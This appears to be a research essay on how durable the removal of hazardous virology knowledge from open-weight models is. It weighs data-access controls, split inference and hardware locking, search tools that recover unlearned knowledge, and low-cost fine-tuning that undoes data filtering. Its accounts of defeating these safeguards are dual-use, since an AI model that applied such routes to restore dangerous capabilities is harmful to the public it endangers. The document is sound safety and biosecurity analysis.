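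- BDL-0 is everything outside the other levels, which means the vast majority of biological data. It would remain open.
- BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.
- BDL-2 adds properties such as host range and the ability to cross between species, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
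- BDL-3 concerns transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical treatment in virus families likely to infect humans.
- BDL-4 is for data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics.

The controls become stricter at higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recording who has accessed the data and limiting how much one person can download in a given time. For especially sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, where approved researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that pass a check. If someone trains a model there on highly hazardous data, its weights should not leave either. Such an environment protects data much as hosting protects a model, because researchers can use the data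 only on a computer that someone else controls.

The evidence for these controls comes from models that work on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers who made the data-level proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing models openly would be less worrying if researchers kept control of the data needed for this kind of retraining.

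The argument carries over only partly to retrieval. A search tool can't return a document its user has no way to obtain. But a language model with a search tool mostly reads prose papers, while the data levels mainly cover sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The proposal also concentrates on newly created data. As Axios points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web, so already published virology would stay available.

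These controls are still largely proposals. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, urges governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and review the restrictions regularly. Pannu told Axios in February 2026 that there was not yet any expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so developers who exclude viral data have to make their best guess.

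Other proposals cover different parts of the problem. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit security organisation NTI, recommends checking who wants to use a biological AI tool, with requirements that depend on the tool's risk. NTI notes that managed access also gives a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) places data governance under prevention, together with measures on AI models, biological AI tools and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening DNA orders could still work against someone who already has both the model and the documents, because they would also need physical material.

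Restricting pathogen data could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, raises this possibility about the data-level proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But officials may not know in the first weeks how significant an outbreak is, so any delay would depend largely on how quickly they were willing to lift the restrictions.

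Search services and publishers have no control over documents that an attacker has already saved. A search tool can search these files offline, where nobody outside will see the queries or the results. Outsiders might notice the attacker only while the documents are being collected. Download limits could slow the collection of documents that are behind a login, but an attacker with a narrow aim may need only a few papers, and could gather them over months or get them from someone else.

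### Keeping a host in the loop

A developer could instead publish a model in a form that people can't run entirely by themselves. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this.

Split inference divides the model's layers between the user's machine and a server. For example, the developer of a model with 36 layers, like gpt-oss-120b, might publish 30 and keep six. The user's machine would run the text through the published layers and send the resulting activations to the server, which would run the remaining six. Since generating each token requires the server, the developer could cut off a user at any time.

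Filtering the user's documents would be harder in this arrangement because the server receives activations, not text. The developer would have to infer the documents' topics from the activations or require users to send the text as well. Some research on split inference aims to keep users' inputs private from the developer, which is good for most users but would make a retrieval filter less effective.

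Split inference also has practical problems. Constant exchange with the server slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the private layers or train substitutes that imitate them. Casper and colleagues think attackers have the advantage when the private portion is small, but researchers don't yet understand how the effort an attack requires grows with the size of the model or the share that is private. Keeping more layers private would presumably help, but the developer would then be running most of the model, as in an ordinary hosted deployment.

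Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure hardware, which checks that it is allowed to run the model. The hardware might also refuse to run the model without an approved retrieval filter. This would address the weakness of a filter on an ordinary computer, where the owner can change any of the software, including the filter. But users would need specialised machines, which many smaller developers could not afford to support. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

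The third method uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes the model in encrypted form and keeps the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it. Users can run the model on their own machines, but they must first send each input, including any retrieved documents, to the developer for encryption. The developer could check the documents at that point. This would suit a retrieval filter well, but it is impractical because existing systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, and even the smaller gpt-oss model has about 21 billion.

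Casper and colleagues don't consider any of these methods a traditional open-weight release, because users can't independently run the full model. Users would also lose some of the benefits of open weights, such as being able to keep using a model after its developer loses interest in it. They present the methods as possible steps towards a full release, during which a developer can watch how people use the model and improve its safeguards. A retrieval filter could work during such a trial, but users could bypass it once the developer published the complete weights. A trial with the filter on could therefore make the model look safer than it would be after release, unless the developer also tested it with an unfiltered search tool.

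## What does removal still achieve when the attacker brings a search tool?

An attacker with unfiltered search can look up what the model no longer knows. How much this makes up for the removal depends on what the attacker needs from the model. The open-book experiment provides little evidence on this, because EleutherAI gave its models the passage containing the answer, so they didn't have to search for it.

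A harmless example shows what else is involved. A cheesemaker's cheddar keeps turning bitter, and she asks a model for help. A useful model would do most of the following:

- **Know what to look for.** Bitterness in cheese often comes from fragments of milk protein, so a search for "bitter peptides" will do better than one for "cheese tastes bad".
- **Find it**, in a dairy science journal or a manual.
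- **Judge whether it is right**, since some of the advice on cheesemaking forums is wrong.
- **Combine sources**, for instance a paper on salt, another on starter cultures and a third on ripening temperature.
- **Supply what no document states**, such as which cause to check first in a small dairy with a warm cellar.

A model that had never read any dairy science would have to get all of this from search, its general knowledge or the cheesemaker.

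### Knowing what to look for

Casper and colleagues suspect that knowledge helps a model search, because human experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their own field. They cite no study for this comparison, but it is plausible because an expert knows the technical terms, who works on the problem, and roughly what the answer should look like.

A model whose hazardous knowledge has been removed is still better equipped than most human novices. If the removal was precise, the model keeps the neighbouring science, so it is more like a biologist from another specialty than a layperson. It can also run hundreds of searches without tiring and learn the right terms from the first pages it opens.

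Models rely heavily on what they already know when they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents (models that search the web repeatedly before answering), traced where the key information in each query came from. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The share rose above 60% later in the search. The agents often guessed an answer from memory and then searched for confirmation.

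The same study removed every document that supported the right answer from the collection the agents were searching. Six models then solved 6.2% of the questions on average, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Without a search tool, they had solved 26.1%. Their searches had led them away from answers they could have given from memory. An agent that can't guess the answer has to follow leads in the documents, and these agents weren't good at that.

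Writing a good search query also takes skill. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) tested how well various models expand search queries. On a COVID-19 collection, stronger models improved the results, while weaker ones added so much noise that the original query worked better. Strong models differ from weak ones in much more than their knowledge of coronaviruses, so this is only loose evidence about the effects of removal.

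People can write down much of what an expert searcher knows. *WebExpert* (2026) describes a search agent that uses rules distilled from earlier questions and curated sources. For a question about government policy, the rules help it specify the province, the period and the type of policy. Review articles and textbooks give similar help with scientific subjects by naming the main problems and the terms for them. A model can therefore search for an overview first and use it to plan later searches. This replaces much of the missing knowledge, though it takes extra steps.

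Those steps can matter to an attacker who knows little. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, assessed two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models avoided giving explicit laboratory protocols, but supplied search terms for finding existing ones and advice on adapting them. A model that had never learned the subject would be worse at providing this kind of help.

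### Finding it

The best evidence that prior knowledge improves a search agent's results also comes from *LiveBrowseComp*, which introduces a test of 335 questions. Each question depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was ready. The models could not have learned these facts in training, and without search they all scored below 2%.

With search, eleven models averaged about 36% on the new test. They had averaged 64% on BrowseComp, an older test of facts that are hard to find on the web. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new test. The new questions don't seem harder in themselves, because human testers using web search solved 30% of the old ones and 31% of the new.

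Part of that loss came from questions the models could already answer from memory. Given four attempts and no search tool, they could answer roughly 20% to 45% of the older questions. The new test took away both those answers and any help they gave in planning a search. An attacker using a model with removed knowledge would lose both too. But the facts in the new test were only weeks old and deliberately obscure. Published virology may be decades old and cited by many later papers, so it should often be easier to find.

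Search also only partly makes up for missing documents when all of them are public. *ProfBench* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on professional tasks that normally come with a set of documents, all available on the open web. Withholding the documents lowered scores by 9.4 to 11.9 points. Web search recovered only 4.1 to 7.0 points, although the models took in 4 to 12 times as much text as the documents contained.

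*NovelAPIBench* (2026) found a larger loss when a 7-billion-parameter model had to write programs using software tools it had never seen. The model completed 71.4% of the tasks when the researchers supplied the right documentation and 51.0% when it had to work from the five passages a search returned. The gap did not close even when the search found the right tool, perhaps because the search returned only part of the documentation or mixed it with distracting text.

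Even imperfect search helps a model greatly with facts it has never learned. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on Aventuria, a fictional world described in German texts. Without retrieval, both scored close to the minimum. The larger model did no better than the smaller one, though its wrong answers used people and places from elsewhere in Aventuria, while the smaller model invented its own. Every version with retrieval did much better.

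### Judging whether it is right

A model's memory protects it against bad documents. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document for each query, which let them control whether the document was true, relevant and from a source that looked credible. They tested twelve search agents on 200 questions from each of two collections.

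When every document was false, all twelve agents still correctly answered at least 10% of the questions from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia, and one version of GPT-5-mini answered 60%. They could ignore the documents because they already knew many of the answers. On the other collection, where they knew almost none, their scores dropped nearly to zero. A model whose hazardous knowledge had been removed would likewise know too little to ignore false documents on that subject.

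An attacker will rarely face a web on which everything is false. Rousseau and colleagues also tried a mixture in which half the documents were false. The true documents agreed with each other because they drew on the same evidence, while the false ones had no common source. An agent that searched several times could in principle pick out the consistent answer without knowing the subject. This would work less well on the real web if many pages had copied the same mistake, or if someone had planted it deliberately.

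Some agents also ignored obvious warning signs. Search-R1, an open-weight search agent, answered about 78% to 80% of questions correctly however disreputable the source looked. The disreputable documents in the experiment were true, so this did no harm, but it suggests the agent would rely on a false one just as readily.

Three human annotators checked a sample of the generated documents, and their comments suggested that some errors were easy to spot with prior knowledge of the topic but plausible to a non-specialist. This was a side observation from a very small exercise, but it fits the comparison that Casper and colleagues draw between experts and novices. Expert attackers can judge for themselves what is accurate, so the model's own knowledge matters less.

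Knowledge in the weights does not always do much to prevent errors with retrieved text either. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions it had answered perfectly from memory. Adding retrieved passages cut its score by 51.2 points, and by 41.6 points even when the right passage was supplied. On questions it could not answer from memory, ordinary retrieval added only 8.0 points. Small models evidently struggle to weigh a document against what they learned in training. Stronger models do much better, but one of the GPT-5.5 versions that SecureBio tested also misread a paper and kept defending the false conclusion until an expert pointed out the mistake, which a novice might have missed.

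### Combining sources

Combining sources depends partly on general reasoning, which survives removal. Search adds little to that reasoning. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that retrieval helped with factual questions but did little for arithmetic word problems. For those problems, the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings that didn't help solve them.

Removal is more likely to take away the background needed to see how one finding bears on another. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained models on new material together with different kinds of supporting text. Text about the surrounding context improved recall of facts more, while text on the prerequisites improved inference more. These models learned the material in training, so the result applies to search only by analogy. It suggests that a model could quote a specialist paper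 accurately and still miss what follows from it. An attacker can also add a textbook chapter to the context, but nobody has shown how much that would help.

A test in a specialist field of physics gives some idea of the gap that remains when a model can search. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) put 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, which compresses fuel until its atoms fuse, to several models. Google's Gemma 4 scored 34.7 from memory and about 49 with either of two research tools, still below the four best models. GPT-5.4 gained much less from retrieval. However, Gemma 4 is also a smaller model, so missing knowledge may not explain all of the difference.

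Models with plenty of knowledge also often fail to use good documents. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, agents that had retrieved a document supporting the answer used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) likewise suggests that when retrieval doesn't help, it is mostly because models ignore the extra text, not because the text misleads them. Better training could fix this weakness in both kinds of model, and an attacker whose model depends on documents would benefit more than an attacker whose model already knows the answers.

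The newest models can be good at combining information from several articles. According to SecureBio, the GPT-5.5 versions collated complicated procedures for growing stem cells from the literature, put them in order, added troubleshooting tips and flagged points on which the articles differed. But their knowledge of biology was intact, and it is unknown how much worse they would have done without part of it.

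### An illustration with ten facts

Small losses at each step add up over a long task. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that a task needs ten facts, that each search for a missing fact succeeds with probability p, and that the searches are independent. A model that already knows k of the facts must find the other 10 − k, so it completes the task with probability

P = p^(10 − k)

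| Chance that one search succeeds | Model that knows eight facts | Model that knows none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% |

When 90% of searches succeed, removing the eight facts cuts the attacker's chance of success from 81% to 35%. When 99% succeed, it cuts the chance only from 98% to 90%. When search is very poor, removal cuts the chance by a far larger factor, but even a model that still has the facts usually fails. The drop in percentage points is largest when about 80% of searches succeed, and it shrinks as search improves beyond that.

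The developer of an open-weight model removes hazardous knowledge once, before release, but an attacker can attach a better search tool every year. A test with the search tools available at release may therefore overstate the protection that removal will give later.

An attacker can also make search more reliable without any new technology. If they notice that a search has failed and try again, with the same independent chance of success, the probability of finding each fact rises from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, which moves them from the third row of the table to the fourth. Noticing the failure is easy when the search returns nothing but much harder when it returns a mistake stated confidently, so the attacker's ability to judge documents may matter more than the quality of the search engine.

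Assuming independence is a simplification, because one review article might contain all ten facts, or the model might lack a term it needs for every search. In the extreme case, where the ten searches succeed or fail together, both models complete the task 90% of the time and removal achieves nothing.

Other omissions make removal look less useful than it may be. A model that retains eight of the ten facts is probably better at searching for the missing ones than a model that has to search for all ten. If the first model's searches succeed 95% of the time and the second's 80%, their chances of completing the task are 90% and 11%. The illustration also gives both models a list of the ten facts to find, which an attacker new to the subject would not have. On the other hand, some real tasks tolerate errors or let the attacker find and correct them by trial.

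### Information that is hard to retrieve

Removal should matter most for information that search fails to find, but only if the model would otherwise have known it, which is often not the case.

If a model learned hazardous knowledge from a paywalled paper, removing that knowledge forces the attacker to obtain a copy. This is probably only a small inconvenience for an attacker who knows which paper they want, because a subscription, a university library or a version on the author's website may be enough. Abstracts are usually free and sometimes contain all the attacker needs. If the developer never had access to the paper, the model did not learn from it and there is nothing to remove.

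Removing knowledge from a model can still help when the model learned it from a page that the owner later took down, because the weights could then be one of the easiest places to get the information. However, models tend to remember poorly what they have seen only once or twice, and pages that many people copied are likely to survive in archives. Removal therefore helps most with material that was common enough for a model to learn but has since become hard to find, which is probably a small category.

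When information is scattered, a model might have an advantage over a search tool because it has already read all the pieces. Casper and colleagues point to research in which models inferred general knowledge from separate hints in their training data. Someone searching for the same pieces has to realise that they belong together. Removal can take this advantage away from an attacker, at least until search agents get better at following long chains of sources. But each piece may look harmless enough to pass a data filter, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from such data.

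SecureBio's results suggest that models have some knowledge that nobody has written down, so removing it could still make a difference when the attacker has a search tool. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, including tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire through practice. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who took the test. On another set of 96 questions about biology that only a handful of experts know, it scored 53.2% and beat every expert except one who had answered only two questions. In a separate conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a follow-up study the researchers had carried out but not yet published.

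Some answers to such questions may be written down in a thesis or an old forum thread. The model may have inferred others from general biology, in which case filtering out documents on dangerous pathogens would not necessarily remove them.

A chess experiment shows how this could happen. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games but never trained them to predict the reply to a check, when the rules require the player to get the king out of danger. One such model had not properly learned this rule, since it put about half of its probability in these positions on moves that would have been legal only if the king were safe. Yet among the legal replies, the move it rated most likely was the one actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance. Models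 trained only on games without any checks also did nearly as well as fully trained ones on a similar test.

The rule about check is in every chess manual, but how to judge which reply is best is much harder to put in writing. The model had missed the rule but learned most of that judgement from the rest of its training. If hazardous biology works the same way, removal mainly takes away what an attacker can look up and leaves much of the judgement they can't.

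Some skills survive removal less well. Marosi and Antal also trained a model on the strings of symbols that chemists use to describe molecules, but not on the symbols that close a ring of atoms. Where a ring should have closed, the model gave the correct symbol a probability of only 0.0004. As the chess models improved, the rest of the training data also contributed less relative to direct training, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. Virology could be closer to either the chemistry or the chess example. Removal would work best against laboratory judgement that a model can learn only from many reports on dangerous pathogens, and least well against skills that it also learns from ordinary microbiology.

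### Comparing models with and without the knowledge

The most useful experiment would give the same search tool and the same complex, realistic task to two otherwise similar models, only one of which knows the hazardous subject. Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested this in large models.

Chen, Liu and colleagues have since made the comparison on simple questions in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026). They used unlearning to remove knowledge of public figures and the *Harry Potter* books from small open-weight models, then tested the original and unlearned models with and without tools such as web search. The table gives their results for one unlearning method, NPO. A higher score means the model gave more of the expected answer.

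| Subject and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| *Harry Potter*, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| *Harry Potter*, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

In each row, tools closed at least half the gap between the original and unlearned models. In the first and third rows, the unlearned model did better with tools than the original model did from memory. The unlearned models also generally used their tools more often on the forgotten subjects, as expected if they could no longer answer directly.

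Missing knowledge probably does not explain all of the largest remaining gap, 13.5 points in the second row. With tools, the unlearned model also scored 11.1 points lower than the original on material it was supposed to remember, so unlearning seems to have done some general damage. The larger Qwen-2.5-7B showed no such damage, and its remaining gap on the forgotten material was only 2 points.

Other unlearning methods gave less consistent results. On public figures, one left a gap of 11.9 points without tools and 13.5 points with them. Tools barely improved that model's answers to direct questions about the forgotten people, although it did as well as the original on neighbouring subjects. It may have become worse at understanding text about the forgotten people as well as at remembering them, like some of the models Peng and colleagues tested.

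These results are a poor guide to hazardous science. Many web pages discuss celebrities and *Harry Potter*, so the answers are easy to find by searching. Each question tests a single fact, and the models have only 4 and 7 billion parameters. Small losses would be more likely to accumulate over a long technical task, as in the ten-fact illustration, but a stronger model would be better at searching and reading. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

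Chen and colleagues also tried to train the models not to recover the forgotten knowledge, penalizing them for looking up the subject and more heavily for revealing the answer. The unlearned Qwen-3-4B's score with tools then fell from 68.6 to 47.5 on public figures and from 29.8 to 15.8 on *Harry Potter*, without much loss in ordinary tool use. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the tools and the prompts, which is realistic for an open-weight model, but they did not consider one who retrains the model.

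A second study shows that a poor search agent can look like successful removal. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models with 8 billion parameters a search tool that covered a fixed set of files about fictitious authors. The models' average score on the forgotten authors fell from 29.7% to 12.9% with the tool, but their score on the authors they were meant to remember also fell, from 34.9% to 17.3%. One of the two model families often returned no answer. The study can't show what removal contributed, because it did not test the original models with the tool and the paper is inconsistent about whether the files covered the forgotten authors.

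The models could use information when they didn't have to search for it themselves. When Lin and colleagues had a separate program retrieve stored notes and put them in the context, the average score on the remembered authors rose to 56.8%. An attacker whose model is bad at using a search tool could do the same, or run the searches by hand.

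## Does removal hold when the attacker also retrains the model?

Removing knowledge by filtering the training data withstands retraining better than most other safeguards in a model's weights, but it doesn't hold for long. In tests on models of up to about seven billion parameters, the computing time for retraining would have cost an attacker less than $100. The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and a search tool can find much of it.

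### The main argument for removal

Anyone who holds the weights can leave out a retrieval filter or train away refusals. EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

Removal looks stronger because retraining can't bring out knowledge that a model never had. The attacker has to teach the model that knowledge. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, co-lead author Stephen Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

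Retrieval weakens this argument in two ways. An attacker who can put the right paper in the model's context may not need to retrain it at all, in which case resistance to retraining doesn't help. The attacker can also train the model on the documents a search finds, which might restore some of the background that helps a model search well and notice mistakes, though nobody has measured this. The attacker can then give the retrained model the same documents to read, a combination that defeated all of EleutherAI's defences.

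### How long the filtered models held out

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the 24,453 biology documents that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning. The longest runs made 10,000 small weight updates, or steps, and covered about 300 million tokens. The filtered models stayed well below the unfiltered baseline on WMDP biology questions throughout. Circuit breaking failed far sooner, and earlier studies had consistently undone other post-training defences within several hundred steps. EleutherAI puts filtering's advantage over such defences at more than tenfold.

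The test was demanding in that the training text closely matched what the filter had removed, because EleutherAI had taken its list of blocked terms from these same documents.

A different attack, which altered the models' activations instead of their weights, was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions. It failed when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the list of options. EleutherAI suspects that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than any biology, which is a reason to be cautious about other results that rely on such tests.

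EleutherAI is more modest about its results than Casper's remark suggests. It says that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of training, and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

### What the computation costs

A standard rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. EleutherAI's longest runs therefore needed about

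6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps a third of that in practice. The run would take about ten hours on one H100 and cost $40 at a rental price of $4 an hour. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* uses EleutherAI's reported running times to reach a similar estimate of about ten hours on the newer H200, or $50.

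That paper treats $50 as the cost of undoing the filter, while EleutherAI says its models withstood the same amount of training. If EleutherAI is right, full recovery costs more, but even ten times as much would be only $500.

Removing the knowledge takes the developer much more compute than retraining takes the attacker. EleutherAI's filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s, nearly 300 times as many chip-hours as one of the longest retraining runs. Not every attacker has to retrain the model either, since one person who has done it can share the new weights with everyone else.

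Larger models cost more to retrain. With the same amount of text, a model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, would need about $6,000 of computing time by this rule, spread over many chips. But larger models may need more or less text. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the cost into the price of each step and the number of steps, and says no one knows how the number of steps will change with model size.

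### Is good data the real obstacle?

EleutherAI thinks an attacker's main obstacle may be getting high-quality training text. Li and colleagues reported that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. EleutherAI infers from this that collecting good text for retraining could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

The $200,000 is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because it also covers the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need for retraining. The biology documents were mostly published papers, which a search tool can find and download cheaply. EleutherAI used an existing collection of these documents. As a precaution, it chose not to release the documents its own filter had removed.

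The case for a data bottleneck is stronger when the knowledge is truly hazardous, because EleutherAI expects that assembling a dangerous dataset would take considerably more expertise than assembling the WMDP one. How much this matters is unclear, since researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

Missing documents obstruct retrieval as well as retraining. An attacker can put public papers in the model's context or train on them, but can do neither if the knowledge was never written down or its owners keep it private. Data is a separate obstacle to retraining mainly because retraining needs more of it. A few papers may be enough to answer a question but far too few to teach the model a subject.

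GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, which deals mainly with specialised biology models, says that when the data is public, filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them, and that retraining has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can now do some of that work, so the skill needed is probably falling.

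### Making language models harder to retrain

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on EleutherAI's filtering. Both removed medical knowledge from small models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about water-saving greenhouses contains one line on salmonella, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the medical words. Rathi and Radford either hid these words from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them.

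The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model, which was trained with medical words hidden, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

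The advantage was much smaller once an attacker could fine-tune the model on medical papers. To match the unfiltered model's predictions of medical text, the largest model trained with medical words hidden needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Hiding the words had set the model back by a factor of thousands, but it catches up quickly in retraining, probably because it already knows English and a good deal of biology.

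In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi published the corresponding figures for DETER, their method of suppressing a subject during training. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
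| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER required 20 times as much text as document filtering alone at the largest model size, up from three times at the smallest. Retraining might become expensive if this trend continued in models hundreds of times larger, but that is a long extrapolation from four model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that the trend holds for larger models or for truly hazardous subjects.

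These amounts are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about as long as a few hundred research papers, which a search tool could easily collect. By the six-times rule, training the largest model on them takes an H100 about 40 seconds and costs less than five cents. Every removal method in the study failed within the amount of retraining Glarou and Jaggi tried.

### The protein models

Developers often train biological models without viral data before releasing the weights. The protein study, published in October 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions, is the most thorough test of this practice so far. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters using ESM-2, a widely used design that learns by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained some models on all the data and others on filtered versions.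 The narrowest filter removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

The protein study found that filtering worked better in larger models. In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The unfiltered models' predictions improved as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the harm to viral predictions came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on some other viruses.

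Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the task of filling in hidden parts of a sequence, this took under 0.04 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) for models of up to 35 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 for the 650-million-parameter model, and 14 to 24 for the largest. The last range corresponds to $47 to $79 of H100 time. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which an attacker interested in viruses might not mind.

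The study suggests that the cost of retraining could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But between the two largest models tested, it grew only about as fast as the number of parameters. If that continued, a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one would cost between $5,000 and $8,000 to retrain. That might put off a hobbyist, but probably not a well-funded group.

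The attacker may not need viral data to recover part of the ability. The researchers also trained the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before this training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

These costs exclude finding and preparing the sequences. The researchers consider that reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public. They also warn that filtering may work less well on protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction, much as a language model uses a search tool.

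The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes filtering in its summary as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". This is hard to reconcile with Casper's claim about the language models, although he also works at AISI. The two kinds of model may behave differently.

### Removing knowledge and slowing relearning

Two other papers from 2026 question whether EleutherAI's own models are as resistant as they seemed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained one of these filtered models and nine models with post-training defences. In the attacker's fastest runs, the filtered model took about 126 steps to score above 60% on WMDP biology questions, while the other models took between 20 and 66 on average. In a slower set of runs, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

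EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only about 53% on these questions before any retraining, so a filtered model that scores above 60% has done more than regain what filtering took away. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to take the test, as EleutherAI suspected in its experiment on activations. That is conjecture, but it would explain much of the apparent conflict with EleutherAI's 10,000-step result.

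The October paper is more theoretical. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether perfect removal would guarantee slow relearning. They use mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If D is a random sample of harmful data and W is the weights of a model trained without it, then

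I(D; W) = 0

The weights reveal nothing about the sample. Rosati and colleagues prove that this alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

One of their examples has only two weights, a and b. The model receives a number x, outputs a × b × x, and should learn to output x. Suppose a developer releases one version with a = 0 and b = 1, and another with both weights at 0. Both always output zero, so neither output contains any information about the right answer. In the first version, raising a improves the output, and a single training step can set it to 1 and solve the task. In the second, changing either weight slightly has no effect while the other is 0, so ordinary training never changes the weights and the model never learns the task.

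Changing a large model's weights can also alter how fast it learns without altering its outputs. Rosati and colleagues made such changes to EleutherAI's models using little compute, then trained the models on some WMDP biology questions and tested them on others. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs of 293 steps each.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
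| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered model, even though its developer had removed nothing. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance EleutherAI reported is an artefact of how the weights were written.

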